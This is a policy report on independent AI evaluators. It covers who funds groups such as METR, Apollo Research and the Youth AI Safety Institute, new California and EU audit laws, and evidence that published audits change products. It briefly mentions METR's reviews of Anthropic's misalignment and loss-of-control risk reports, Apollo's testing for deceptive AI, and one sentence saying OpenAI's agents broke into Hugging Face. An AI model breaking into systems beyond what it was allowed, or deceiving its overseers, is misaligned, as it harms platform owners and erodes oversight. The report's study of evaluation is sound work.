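The Youth AI Safety Institute also publishes surveys. Its October report, *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion*, covered 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17. Nearly half of the 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot or AI companion, as had more than a third of the 9-year-olds, although the most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13. If each year of age was equally represented, the survey included about 135 nine-year-olds, so the figure for them has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

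Surveys like this provide the number of users, which incident databases lack, but they don't show who was harmed. The Institute plans to study AI's effects on well-being and on social and cognitive development, and $20 million a year is enough to follow several thousand families over time. But quick product ratings will compete for that money, and they get much more press attention than a five-year study does in its second year.

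Fowler also describes plans to test models before their release. The Institute can do most of its current work through public accounts, but it could test unreleased models only if the developer granted access. Anthropic and OpenAI would then control some of the Institute's access as well as some of its money. The Institute also wants to build open-source tests that developers can run themselves. These could improve many products quickly, but the Institute would have to keep other questions secret for its own ratings.

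### Does the Institute avoid advocacy?

When Hendrix asked whether the Institute might one day call for banning AI in schools, Reed answered that it was "not going to do advocacy". Reed said the Institute would provide evidence and ratings, while Common Sense Media would push as hard as it could for rules on AI companions. This division is sensible in principle, but the same people do both jobs.

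Reed moved between the two roles during the interview. He described laws that "we" had helped to pass in California, including one on transparency for the most capable AI models, and said there was a good chance of passing strong chatbot rules there in 2026. Murthy said in the Institute's launch announcement that "we urgently need policies and institutions" that demand transparency and enforce accountability. Common Sense Media's research director wrote the Institute's article about the October survey. Later that month Common Sense Media organised a summit where advocates for children called for guardrails around AI. *'Social Media on Steroids.' Advocates for Children Call for Guardrails Around AI* (Luscombe, 2026) lists Murthy among the speakers.

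Common Sense Media has also negotiated with OpenAI, a company it tests, over a proposed law. In October 2025 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill the group had backed to restrict companion chatbots for children. The group then proposed a ballot measure so that voters could decide instead. OpenAI filed a competing measure in December. In January 2026 the two announced a joint measure, and OpenAI promised money for the campaign. Four months later the OpenAI Foundation appeared among the Institute's first funders.

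A campaign group often has to compromise to get a law passed. A joint measure might have protected more children than a contest in which OpenAI could outspend its opponents many times over. But compromise is a bad way to decide what counts as safe. If Common Sense Media agreed to a law weaker than paediatricians wanted, and the Institute later found that a chatbot obeying it still harmed children, the finding would embarrass the Institute's parent organisation, which had told voters the law was good enough. Hendrix told Reed that rival groups in the ballot fights had already asked how far Common Sense Media's recommendations differed from what companies wanted.

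None of this shows that the deal changed a rating, and the October report on ChatGPT for Teens suggests it didn't. The Institute's claim is true in the narrow sense that its ratings come without a bill attached, but a reader can't treat the evidence and the campaign as the work of separate organisations. Stronger separation would mean giving the Institute its own governing board, keeping lobbyists from seeing results before the public does, and barring anyone who negotiates with a company from supervising a test of its products.

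### METR: no company money, but company consent

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether developers might lose control of advanced AI systems. It doesn't measure harm to ordinary users, but its funding rules are stricter than the Institute's. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it can't take donations made or directed by employees of the leading developers. Most of its money comes from foundations and individual donors, and it has a small contract with the European Union's AI Office.

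METR's rule on donations used to be looser. In an older post, its founder, Beth Barnes, said it was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. The tighter rule hasn't left METR short of money, since METR's *Updates* reports that it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Groups that study discrimination or self-harm may find donors less generous, because METR's subject attracts donors who think AI could cause a global catastrophe.

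Developers give METR large amounts of free tokens, the units in which companies charge for use of their models. If a developer stopped providing them, METR could probably buy them with its donations. But it couldn't buy access to internal data, and a developer that disliked a report could decline to take part in the next one.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced much deeper access for METR. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff got office space, company hardware and nearly the same use of internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared such arrangements to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

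*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time, whereas a bank can't send its regulator away. Gyges also considers METR too small and too close to the people it examines. Some of the ties that concern Gyges, such as having lived with or dated someone at the client, would normally require a financial auditor to step aside. METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees.

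It is hard to dispute that access can be revoked. The social ties are also a real weakness, though METR disclosed them. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* states that METR never meant to claim that it had audited anything or that it provided "meaningful oversight or accountability", so Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors looks like the bigger overstatement.

### The Anthropic reviews

METR's reviews in 2026 were often critical. Anthropic publishes reports on whether its models could cause a catastrophe, for example by taking over AI research and speeding it up beyond what people can supervise. In February, Anthropic concluded that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's reviewers wrote in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

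In the autumn, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing unintended aims. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mostly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact METR's review and did neither, though METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments.

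On November 5 METR published two more documents. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much faster Anthropic's models were improving.

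Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half METR staff worked full-time for eleven weeks, holding about fifteen interviews and studying internal data. They judged that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Scores on Anthropic's own version of a combined benchmark had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Adding other developers' models to the analysis lowered the figure to 1.4.

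The access let METR find a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it wrote privately. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public report in August described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate of just under two and called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's wording was accurate, and Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. But readers could not tell from "not yet" whether the figure was closer to 1.5 or 1.97, and outside testing would not have resolved the ambiguity.

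Anthropic kept a right to redact when it gave METR this access. It removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that the evidence could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is much better than leaving the redactions undisclosed, since readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

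Outsiders still can't check METR's judgement. If a sceptic prefers the estimate of 1.4 to METR's figure of about two, METR can't show them most of the evidence that persuaded it, and another team can't use that evidence to reach its own estimate. The redactions may be justified, because evidence about how Anthropic speeds up its research could help rivals do the same. But Anthropic decided which of its own secrets to redact, and no outsider ruled on whether each redaction was necessary.

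Cotra (2026), a METR staff member writing in a personal capacity, had made a similar argument six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra argues that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might escape human control. An accountant can give a one-line opinion because other accountants agree on what it means. When experts still disagree about the methods, they need to see the evidence to improve those methods.

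The same argument applies to research on chatbots and mental health because it is at a similar stage, but a developer would have a weaker case for redaction. The number of children who discussed suicide with a chatbot wouldn't help a rival build a better model, and publishing only totals can protect the privacy of the people counted. An evaluator could therefore let the company redact technical secrets and personal details, but not counts of harm. It could also open each report, as METR does, by stating what the company was entitled to remove and whether it did so.

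### Apollo Research and the case for payment

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour such as deception, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be fairly compensated. It says it generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a market price. It wants evaluation to become more like larger, established industries, and is open to other ways of paying once the field has matured.

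Evaluators have good reasons to charge companies for testing their models. A rich company can easily afford the test, and a donor's money could instead fund a study of people whom no company wants to ask about. Paid work also makes an evaluator less dependent on a few donors.

Apollo has four rules to limit the conflict of interest:

- Its pay can't depend on the outcome.
- It takes no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate.
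- Staff with a financial interest in a company take no part in evaluating it.
- It refuses work that would misrepresent its research.

These rules deal with crude forms of influence, but a developer that pays in full for a critical report can still hire someone else next time, as the factories in Gujarat could. The rules also don't limit the share of Apollo's income that can come from one client. Several developers could solve both problems by paying into a fund that assigned the work, and Apollo would still earn a market price.

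Apollo also starts every project at its highest level of secrecy, and staff have to justify sharing more. That makes sense for an organisation that might find a way to make a model more dangerous, but it would be a bad default for tests of children's chatbots, because most of the findings are warnings that parents can use.

### Working without permission

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, AI Forensics and AlgorithmWatch don't need a developer's consent for most of their work, because they use ordinary accounts, collect a system's public output, or request data under European law. All three choose their own targets and decide when to publish, and X could not have redacted the Center's or AI Forensics' counts of sexualised images.

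Bodies that don't need a company's permission for their work see much less of what happens inside it. METR could compare Anthropic's public and private reports, but the Center can find out what X's staff knew about Grok only through a leak or a lawsuit. Companies can also put pressure on these bodies. In 2021 AlgorithmWatch ended a project that gathered Instagram data from volunteers because it feared legal action by Facebook, which denied threatening to sue.

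The table compares all six bodies. "Access" means what they mostly use now.

| Body | Legal form | Who pays | Who chooses targets | Access | Who can cut or block a report | Harms covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Youth AI Safety Institute | Part of a US non-profit | Foundations, wealthy donors, Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest | The Institute | Ordinary accounts and surveys | Nobody outside, by its own account | Harm to children and teenagers |
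| METR | US non-profit | Donors and a small EU contract, plus free tokens from developers | METR, where developers agree | Unreleased models, internal data and staff interviews | The developer can redact confidential material, and had a veto over some reviews | Loss of control |
| Apollo Research | Private research organisation | Mostly the organisations it works for | Apollo and its client | Whatever the contract allows | Depends on the contract, and Apollo withholds risky findings itself | Catastrophic risks, such as deceptive AI |
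| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Non-profit | Mostly foundations and public donations | The Center | Ordinary accounts, APIs and public posts | Nobody outside | Self-harm advice, hate, disinformation and sexualised images |
| AI Forensics | European non-profit | Mostly grants | AI Forensics | Public outputs and data it collects from platforms | Nobody outside | Harm from platforms and chatbots, including sexualised images |
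| AlgorithmWatch | German non-profit | Mostly foundations, with some public money | AlgorithmWatch | Public data, volunteers and legal requests | Nobody outside | Discrimination and automated decisions, among others |

No body in the table has both deep access and complete control over publication. The Institute could become the first if it negotiated access to usage data and kept its present promise. It would need to settle the publication terms before accepting the data, because a developer has much less reason to agree to them afterwards.

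### Who is left out

AI evaluation bodies give too little attention to automated decisions that people never see. Software that scores tenants or job applicants is often behind a landlord's or employer's login, so evaluators can't reach it with an ordinary account. AlgorithmWatch studies this kind of discrimination, but the largest budgets in the table go to children's products and loss of control. An evaluator could study hiring software by asking a few hundred job applicants to share their applications and results, or by persuading employers to allow paired tests.

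Harms that develop slowly are another gap. None of the bodies in the table regularly follows the same people for years to learn whether heavy chatbot use leaves them lonelier, less skilled or more dependent. Adults also get less attention than teenagers, especially people with serious mental illness and older people who lose money to scams that use AI. Evaluators can also miss small companion apps because they start with products that have hundreds of millions of users.

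Coverage is weakest in Africa, Latin America and most of Asia. All six bodies are based in the United States or Europe. Common Sense Media has begun to study other countries, but its *What Kids and Families Think About AI in France, Germany, and Italy* (November 2026) covers only wealthy ones. Many of the children who use the same chatbots live in India, Nigeria or Brazil. A safeguard written for American teenagers may not recognise local slang for self-harm in those countries, and may offer a helpline that doesn't exist there.

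Testing more languages would be fairly cheap. Software could run 300 conversations in each of 20 languages, 6,000 in total, in a day. It would be harder to find clinicians and young people who speak each language to write the messages and judge the replies. An evaluator in California could pay organisations in countries where the languages are spoken to do this, but those organisations should also help choose which harms to test for, because a team in Lagos might care less about companion chatbots than about lending apps that use AI to decide who gets credit.

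## What role does the law give to independent evaluators?

Laws can set who is qualified to evaluate AI, require companies to open their records to evaluators, and give evaluators' findings weight in court. On September 9, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which deal mostly with who is qualified. The next day he signed SB 1119, which requires outside audits of some chatbots that children use.

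### California's new rules for auditors

SB 813 creates the *independent verification organisation* (IVO), a private body that the state designates as expert in assessing the risks of AI systems. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to publish its criteria for designation. Applicants will have to document their qualifications and the tests and methods they plan to use. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, for example over a conflict of interest, a false statement in an audit report or a lapse in cybersecurity.

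Non-profits and universities can apply, but the law defines an AI auditor as someone who audits "on behalf of a third party". A group that chooses its own targets, as the Center for Countering Digital Hate does, may therefore not qualify. Being designated an IVO does not give a group the right to see a company's records, and SB 813 explicitly states that no one is required to hire an IVO.

To judge independence, the agency must consider whether an IVO relies on the assessed company for its operations or management, and whether that company can control its conclusions. The company may pay the IVO at market rates as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result, which rules out a bonus for a clean report. But an IVO may still hope to be hired again, an incentive that probably mattered more than bonuses to Gujarat's pollution auditors. SB 813 includes neither random assignment nor repeat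 tests.

An evaluator can also depend on a company for more than fees. In 2026, METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR used about $400,000 worth of free API credits from OpenAI, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the website of the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813.

AB 1405 covers a wider group. From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without joining a public state registry. Auditors must disclose the standards they use and the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate, and keep their records for ten years. Anyone can report an auditor for misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor who breaks the rules, after giving notice and a chance to respond.

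The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) also limits conflicts of interest. Auditors can't review their own work, and a firm can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the audited company on the subject of the audit. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit, so they could join the company as soon as their part in it ends. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead.

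| | SB 813 | AB 1405 | SB 1119 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main effect | The state designates IVOs | Auditors must register | Large companies must have their children's companion chatbots audited |
| Deadline | Criteria by January 2028 | Registry by January 2029 | First audits by January 2029 |
| Must a company have an audit? | No | No | Yes, with exceptions |
| Who gets the results? | The law doesn't specify | The audited company | The company, which sends a summary to the attorney general and posts another online |

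### Do these audits measure harm?

SB 813 and AB 1405 define a covered audit as one that assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" a company needs in order to comply with state law. Such an audit can show that a company has a written plan for users in crisis, that a senior manager is responsible for it, and that staff follow it. This is useful evidence about the company's conduct, but not about what happened to its users.

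The definition does help outside critics, because a non-profit that tests a public chatbot probably doesn't have to register. It examines the chatbot's replies rather than the company's internal controls.

SB 1119 deals more directly with harm. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), from July 2027 a company that offers a companion chatbot to children must assess the chatbot's risks before releasing a new or substantially changed version. These risks include physical and financial harm, severe emotional harm, serious invasions of privacy and illegal discrimination. After its first audit, the company must be audited every two years, with an extra audit before any substantial change that raises the risk to children.

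The auditor's main task is to describe the company's policies, its safeguards and the tests it ran on them. The law guarantees access to the documents needed for this, but it doesn't require the auditor to test the chatbot or contact any child. Suppose a company tested its chatbot with 1,000 crisis messages and got a suitable referral 950 times. The auditor could confirm the count, but the audit wouldn't show how many children using the chatbot hadn't received a suitable referral, or what they did next.

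The public will see even less than the auditor does. The company writes both summaries, although an executive must attest that the attorney general's version is accurate. The attorney general can obtain the full report only for cause and must keep it confidential.

A company that excludes children must check users' ages but does not need an audit. Companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are also exempt from audits until 2032, which probably covers most small companion apps.

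The first audits may also be subject to no detailed rules on auditors' independence. SB 1119 included such rules, but they were to apply only if AB 1405 failed. AB 1405 passed, but its rules bind only registered auditors, and nobody has to register before 2029. An unregistered auditor who completes a child safety audit in 2028 would apparently have to meet only SB 1119's general requirement to be an "independent third-party auditor".

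Other parts of SB 1119 may produce better evidence of harm than its audits do. By January 2028 the attorney general must set up a public channel for complaints about companion chatbots. A company that knows a child died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot must preserve the relevant conversations for at least three years. The coroner in Molly Russell's case waited years for technology companies to hand over data. SB 1119 gives researchers no right to see the preserved records, but the records are more likely to still exist when a court or coroner asks for them.

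### Who supported and opposed the laws

The July 2026 version of SB 813 would have created a seven-member commission to write AI safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough to judge standards for fields as different as healthcare, finance and transport, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The Chamber also thought the bill left the standards' legal force unclear. Legislators removed the commission in August, which resolved much of the Chamber's objection.

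The Chamber and other trade groups had earlier opposed AB 1405, saying the AI auditing field was "virtually non-existent" and lacked standards and resources. The committee's staff concluded that the main obstacle to mandatory audits was that no rules set out who may conduct them. If the staff are right, the Chamber's complaint supports regulating auditors as much as it supports waiting.

The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association, still opposed SB 813 after the August changes. It argued that California should decide which uses of AI need an outside check before designating anyone to do it. It also pointed out that the law doesn't require an IVO to have minimum experience, a record of similar work, or methods that someone else has validated. This criticism is fair, because customers and juries may trust a state designation without knowing how few qualifications it requires.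 The agency could still add such requirements before 2028.

The Alliance prefers risk management programmes and impact assessments, which companies carry out on their own products. This alternative is less convincing because, although it can improve a product, it leaves the company in control of the evidence, as Meta was with Project Mercury.

OpenAI belongs to the Alliance but endorsed all three California bills on September 9, after the legislature had passed them. Writing for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) said the company would prefer federal requirements and had reconsidered some bills because of a recent jump in AI capabilities. Anthropic has called for mandatory outside testing of the most capable models, but it is not on the Assembly committee's July list of SB 813's supporters.

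Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told CIO Dive that the two auditor laws were a "first step" towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. For now, she said, the laws would help businesses find an assessor if they need one.

### Other states and Congress

Illinois went further than SB 813 by making audits compulsory, but its law addresses a different kind of harm. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026 (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). Developers of the largest models must hire an outside auditor every year if their annual earnings exceed $500 million. Auditors get all the material they reasonably need, and the company must publish a summary of their findings. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the law. The audits check compliance with rules on catastrophic risk, so a developer could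 pass every year even if its chatbot gave teenagers advice on self-harm.

Connecticut also has a pilot programme, in a bill called SB 5, and Ohio has a proposal for IVOs. TechNet, a technology trade group, told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that these would leave companies with conflicting requirements. Companies may have to pay for several similar audits, though California's laws reduce that cost somewhat by accepting audits done under other laws if they cover substantially the same ground.

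The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have a federal centre license IVOs. Large developers would have to retain a licensed IVO twice a year and give it unredacted documents and access to staff. The centre could discipline IVOs and refer their findings to the attorney general.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals as of early December, none of them law. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

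Anthropic has circulated a bill of its own, which Politico published in October. It would not require evaluators to have a licence, although Anthropic's June policy framework had suggested exploring one. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic said it would rewrite that part.

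If evaluators didn't need licences, small groups that criticise developers would avoid the cost of getting one, but a developer could choose a friendly evaluator with no track record. The June framework offered stronger protection than AB 1405 in one respect, because evaluators would publish their reviews and could criticise the developer's conduct, as long as they didn't disclose confidential information.

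Illinois's law and Anthropic's June framework cover only catastrophic risks. Anthropic's list consists of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the others worse. The three December proposals concern the most capable models, so they would probably not cover a hiring program or a small companion app. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to covering everyday harm because it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people.

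### Outside checks in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, but it doesn't require independent testers. Companies can show that they comply by following the European Commission's voluntary code of practice. Developers that sign the code agree to use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own staff before releasing a model with "systemic risk".

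A developer is exempt from using outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early and openly but found nobody qualified. The second exemption weakens the rule when evaluators are scarce, so developers have little reason to help the field grow.

After releasing a model, signatories must give some outside evaluators free access to it for further research. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who meet certain conditions, a protection much like the safe harbours that Longpre and colleagues proposed. The code requires every signatory to examine four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also tells developers to look for other large-scale risks, including those to public health and fundamental rights. A developer could study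 chatbots' effects on mental health under that heading, but it has much more freedom to decide that this is unnecessary than it has with the four required risks.

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers access to data. The Act also requires the largest platforms and search engines to have an outside audit every year. Each company chooses and pays its auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result, and no auditor may audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. An auditor also can't sell the company other services related to the subject of the audit in the year before or after it. Large accounting firms did most of the first audits, which were published in late 2024.

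These audits cover ordinary harms, since the platforms have duties concerning children and users' well-being. But like California's audits, they mainly check whether a company has met its duties, such as assessing risks and acting on them. OpenAI will need an audit for at least ChatGPT's search function, now that the Commission has put that function on the list.

The EU could instead have funded the audits through a fee on the platforms and had the Commission assign the auditors. Under the same law, the Commission already charges the largest platforms a yearly fee, capped at 0.05% of their worldwide net income, to fund its supervision of them.

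### New York City's hiring law

New York City began enforcing compulsory audits of AI hiring software in July 2023, but few employers published any. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses software to score or rank job applicants must have an independent auditor check it for bias no more than a year before using it, post a summary of the results, and notify applicants at least ten business days in advance.

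The auditor compares how often the software selects people from different groups. Suppose it selects 200 of 500 men (40%) and 150 of 500 women (30%). The *impact ratio* for women is the lower rate divided by the higher one, 0.30 / 0.40, or 0.75. The audit must report these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

An audit that uses records of past applicants provides evidence of how the software treated real people, which California's audits of internal controls don't have to do. This evidence doesn't prove discrimination, because the groups may differ in qualifications, and the audit leaves out age and disability. Local Law 144 also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that posts a ratio of 0.4 has complied and can keep using the software, though the employer may be breaking older laws against discrimination.

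For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18, or less than 5%, and notices to applicants from 13. The researchers called the result "null compliance" because a missing audit could mean either that an employer was breaking the law or that it had no duty to post one. Some employers may not have used such software. Others may have decided that the law didn't apply to them, because the city's rules cover software only if it largely replaces human judgement, for example if its score counts for more than any other factor. An employer can say that its managers give the score less weight than that, and an outsider can't check.

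Employers also had a reason not to publish. A low impact ratio could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination, while the fine for a first violation of Local Law 144 is at most $500. Later violations can cost up to $1,500 each, and each day of use is a separate violation, so fines for a full year could in theory exceed $500,000. But employers had little reason to fear those fines if nobody was looking for violations.

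*Enforcement of Local Law 144*, a December 2025 report by New York's state comptroller, who audits public agencies, describes how the city enforced the law. The city department in charge relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Applicants can't complain about software they don't know exists, and even those who tried might have failed, because the city's helpline misdirected three-quarters of the comptroller's test calls on the subject. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

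California's child safety audits should be easier to police because they apply to only a few large companies. Each company must send the attorney general a summary, so a missing summary should be easy to notice. But each company will still be the first to decide whether its product counts as a companion chatbot, and the maker of a general-purpose assistant could argue that its product doesn't.

### Certification in return for legal protection

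A legislature could reward companies that volunteer for audits instead of making audits compulsory. Under an early version of SB 813, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model then injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. The certifiers would have had to verify that developers had exercised "heightened care", according to an analysis by the Senate Judiciary Committee.

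Under such a system, companies would have a strong reason to give evaluators access even if no law required it. They would also know in advance how much care a court was likely to consider enough, which matters most to small developers that can't afford a long lawsuit. The public might be better off if certification prevented a third of all injuries, even if the remaining victims found it harder to win compensation.

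But those victims would suffer for the certifier's mistakes. The early bill's list of risks for certifiers to address included cyberattacks, biological weapons and "malign persuasion", while the legal protection covered personal injury and property damage generally. A developer might therefore have used a certificate earned mostly for its work on biological weapons to defend itself against a lawsuit by the parents of a teenager who had harmed herself.

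Legal protection would also make it more profitable for a developer to find a lenient certifier. If a developer expected to pay $50 million a year in injury claims and a certificate would defeat half of them, the certificate would be worth $25 million a year. That is at least 40 times Brundage and colleagues' estimate for a basic audit. The developer could afford to pay several times the normal fee to a certifier that was unlikely to refuse it a certificate, so the certifier's temptation to lie, *F* in the Gujarat model, would be much larger.

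Less evidence of harm might also reach the public. The public learned of Project Mercury only through a lawsuit, and fewer internal documents would come out if a certificate helped developers defeat cases early or discouraged lawyers from bringing them.

American law gives some manufacturers more protection from lawsuits than others when they meet federal safety requirements. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that federal approval of the riskiest medical devices blocks most claims under state law that an approved design was unsafe. Car crash victims, by contrast, can generally still sue a manufacturer that met every federal safety standard. The rule for cars seems to fit AI certification better, since certifiers don't yet have established methods or anything like the clinical trial evidence that regulators require for high-risk devices.

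California dropped the presumption from the final SB 813, under which the fact that a company had an audit under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that its AI caused harm. Because this wording covers the fact of the audit, not its result, a company could tell a jury that it had been audited even if the auditor had found serious problems. The injured person's lawyers would need to get the report and show the jury what it said.

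The Business Software Alliance sees the opposite danger, that juries will hold the lack of an audit against a company and so make voluntary audits compulsory in practice. That pressure would fall mainly on companies that chose not to be audited, and it seems reasonable for a jury to consider that choice.

A legislature that still wanted to reward certification could limit the protection to harms the certifier had tested for, end it when the product changed substantially, and require the company to publish the report, leaving out only private data and trade secrets. It could also give certified companies an advantage in bidding for government contracts, which would not affect injured people's right to sue.

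## Does publishing independent evidence reduce harm?

Most independent evaluators can't order a company to change anything, so their published findings make people safer only if somebody else acts on them. Published tests have led companies to change AI products, sometimes within weeks, but there is still no good evidence that fewer people were harmed as a result.

### From a finding to less harm

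| Who acts on the finding | What they can do | Why harm might not fall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer or deployer | Fix the product | The fix covers only the published examples |
| Customers | Stop using it | They switch to something no safer |
| Shops and suppliers | Withdraw the product, or the AI model inside it | The maker finds another shop or supplier |
| Regulators and legislatures | Fine the company or ban the product | Action takes years, or nobody enforces it |
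| Courts | Make the company pay victims | Victims don't know about the harm or can't prove its cause |
| Insurers | Charge riskier companies more | The test results don't predict claims |

Customers don't reliably act on warnings. In January 2026 Common Sense Media reported that 27% of the replies it got from AI toys were inappropriate. In its poll, 80% of parents were at least moderately concerned about hacking and other security risks, yet nearly half had bought an AI toy or considered buying one. Customers who do switch products may choose a worse one. If families replace a toy that fails 20% of safety tests with an untested one that would fail 30%, their children are worse off, even though the warning was accurate. Some people, such as job applicants, can't choose the software that scores them, so audits published under New York City's hiring law could help applicants only if an employer,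 a court or the city acted.

Courts have used outside evidence, as in New Mexico's case against Meta, but the jury in that case also heard from the state's own investigators, so nobody can say how much the researchers' evidence influenced the verdict. The insurance route is the most speculative, because insurers that cover chatbot companies have few claims to compare with test results, which gives them little basis for changing premiums.

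### When does the evaluator deserve the credit?

A product that improves after a critical report may have improved for other reasons. The company may already have been planning the change, or every company's product may have been getting better.

Chance alone can also make a product seem to improve after an evaluator publicises its worst result. Suppose an evaluator tests 20 toys in 50 conversations each, and every toy has a true failure rate of 10%. The toy with the worst result will fail in about nine conversations, or 18%. If the evaluator names that toy and tests it again, it will probably fail in about five. Publication will seem to have nearly halved the toy's failure rate, even though the toy hasn't changed.

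Comparing the named products with similar unnamed ones removes some of these doubts, because evaluators then attribute only the named products' extra improvement to publication. The comparison is most reliable when the evaluator randomly chooses which products to name first. Few evaluators can test everything at once anyway, so they could randomize the order and retest both groups before naming the second.

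Even this would show only that a hazard had become smaller. To show that harm fell, researchers would need injury records like those IIHS used to compare crash ratings with deaths.

### Gender Shades

The best-known comparison of named and unnamed companies comes from face analysis. In 2017 Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, tested three companies' software for guessing whether a face was a man's or a woman's. They tested it on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three products correctly classified more than 99% of lighter-skinned men but misclassified between 21% and 35% of darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru published the results, with the companies' names, in early 2018 as *Gender Shades*.

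IBM, Microsoft and Face++, a service from the Chinese company Megvii, released new versions within seven months of the audit. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) tested these versions on the same photographs in August 2018. It also tested software from Amazon and Kairos, a smaller American firm, neither of which *Gender Shades* had named.

| Company | Named in *Gender Shades*? | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2018 | Errors on all faces, 2018 |
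| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |

Raji and Buolamwini calculated that the three named companies' error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Face analysis was improving quickly at the time, so the companies might have made the same progress without an audit. Comparing them with Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named, gives stronger evidence of its effect than their before-and-after results alone. If industry-wide progress fully explained the improvement, Amazon and Kairos should have been nearly as accurate by August 2018, but Amazon's software still misclassified 85 of the 271 darker-skinned women, while Microsoft's misclassified only about four.

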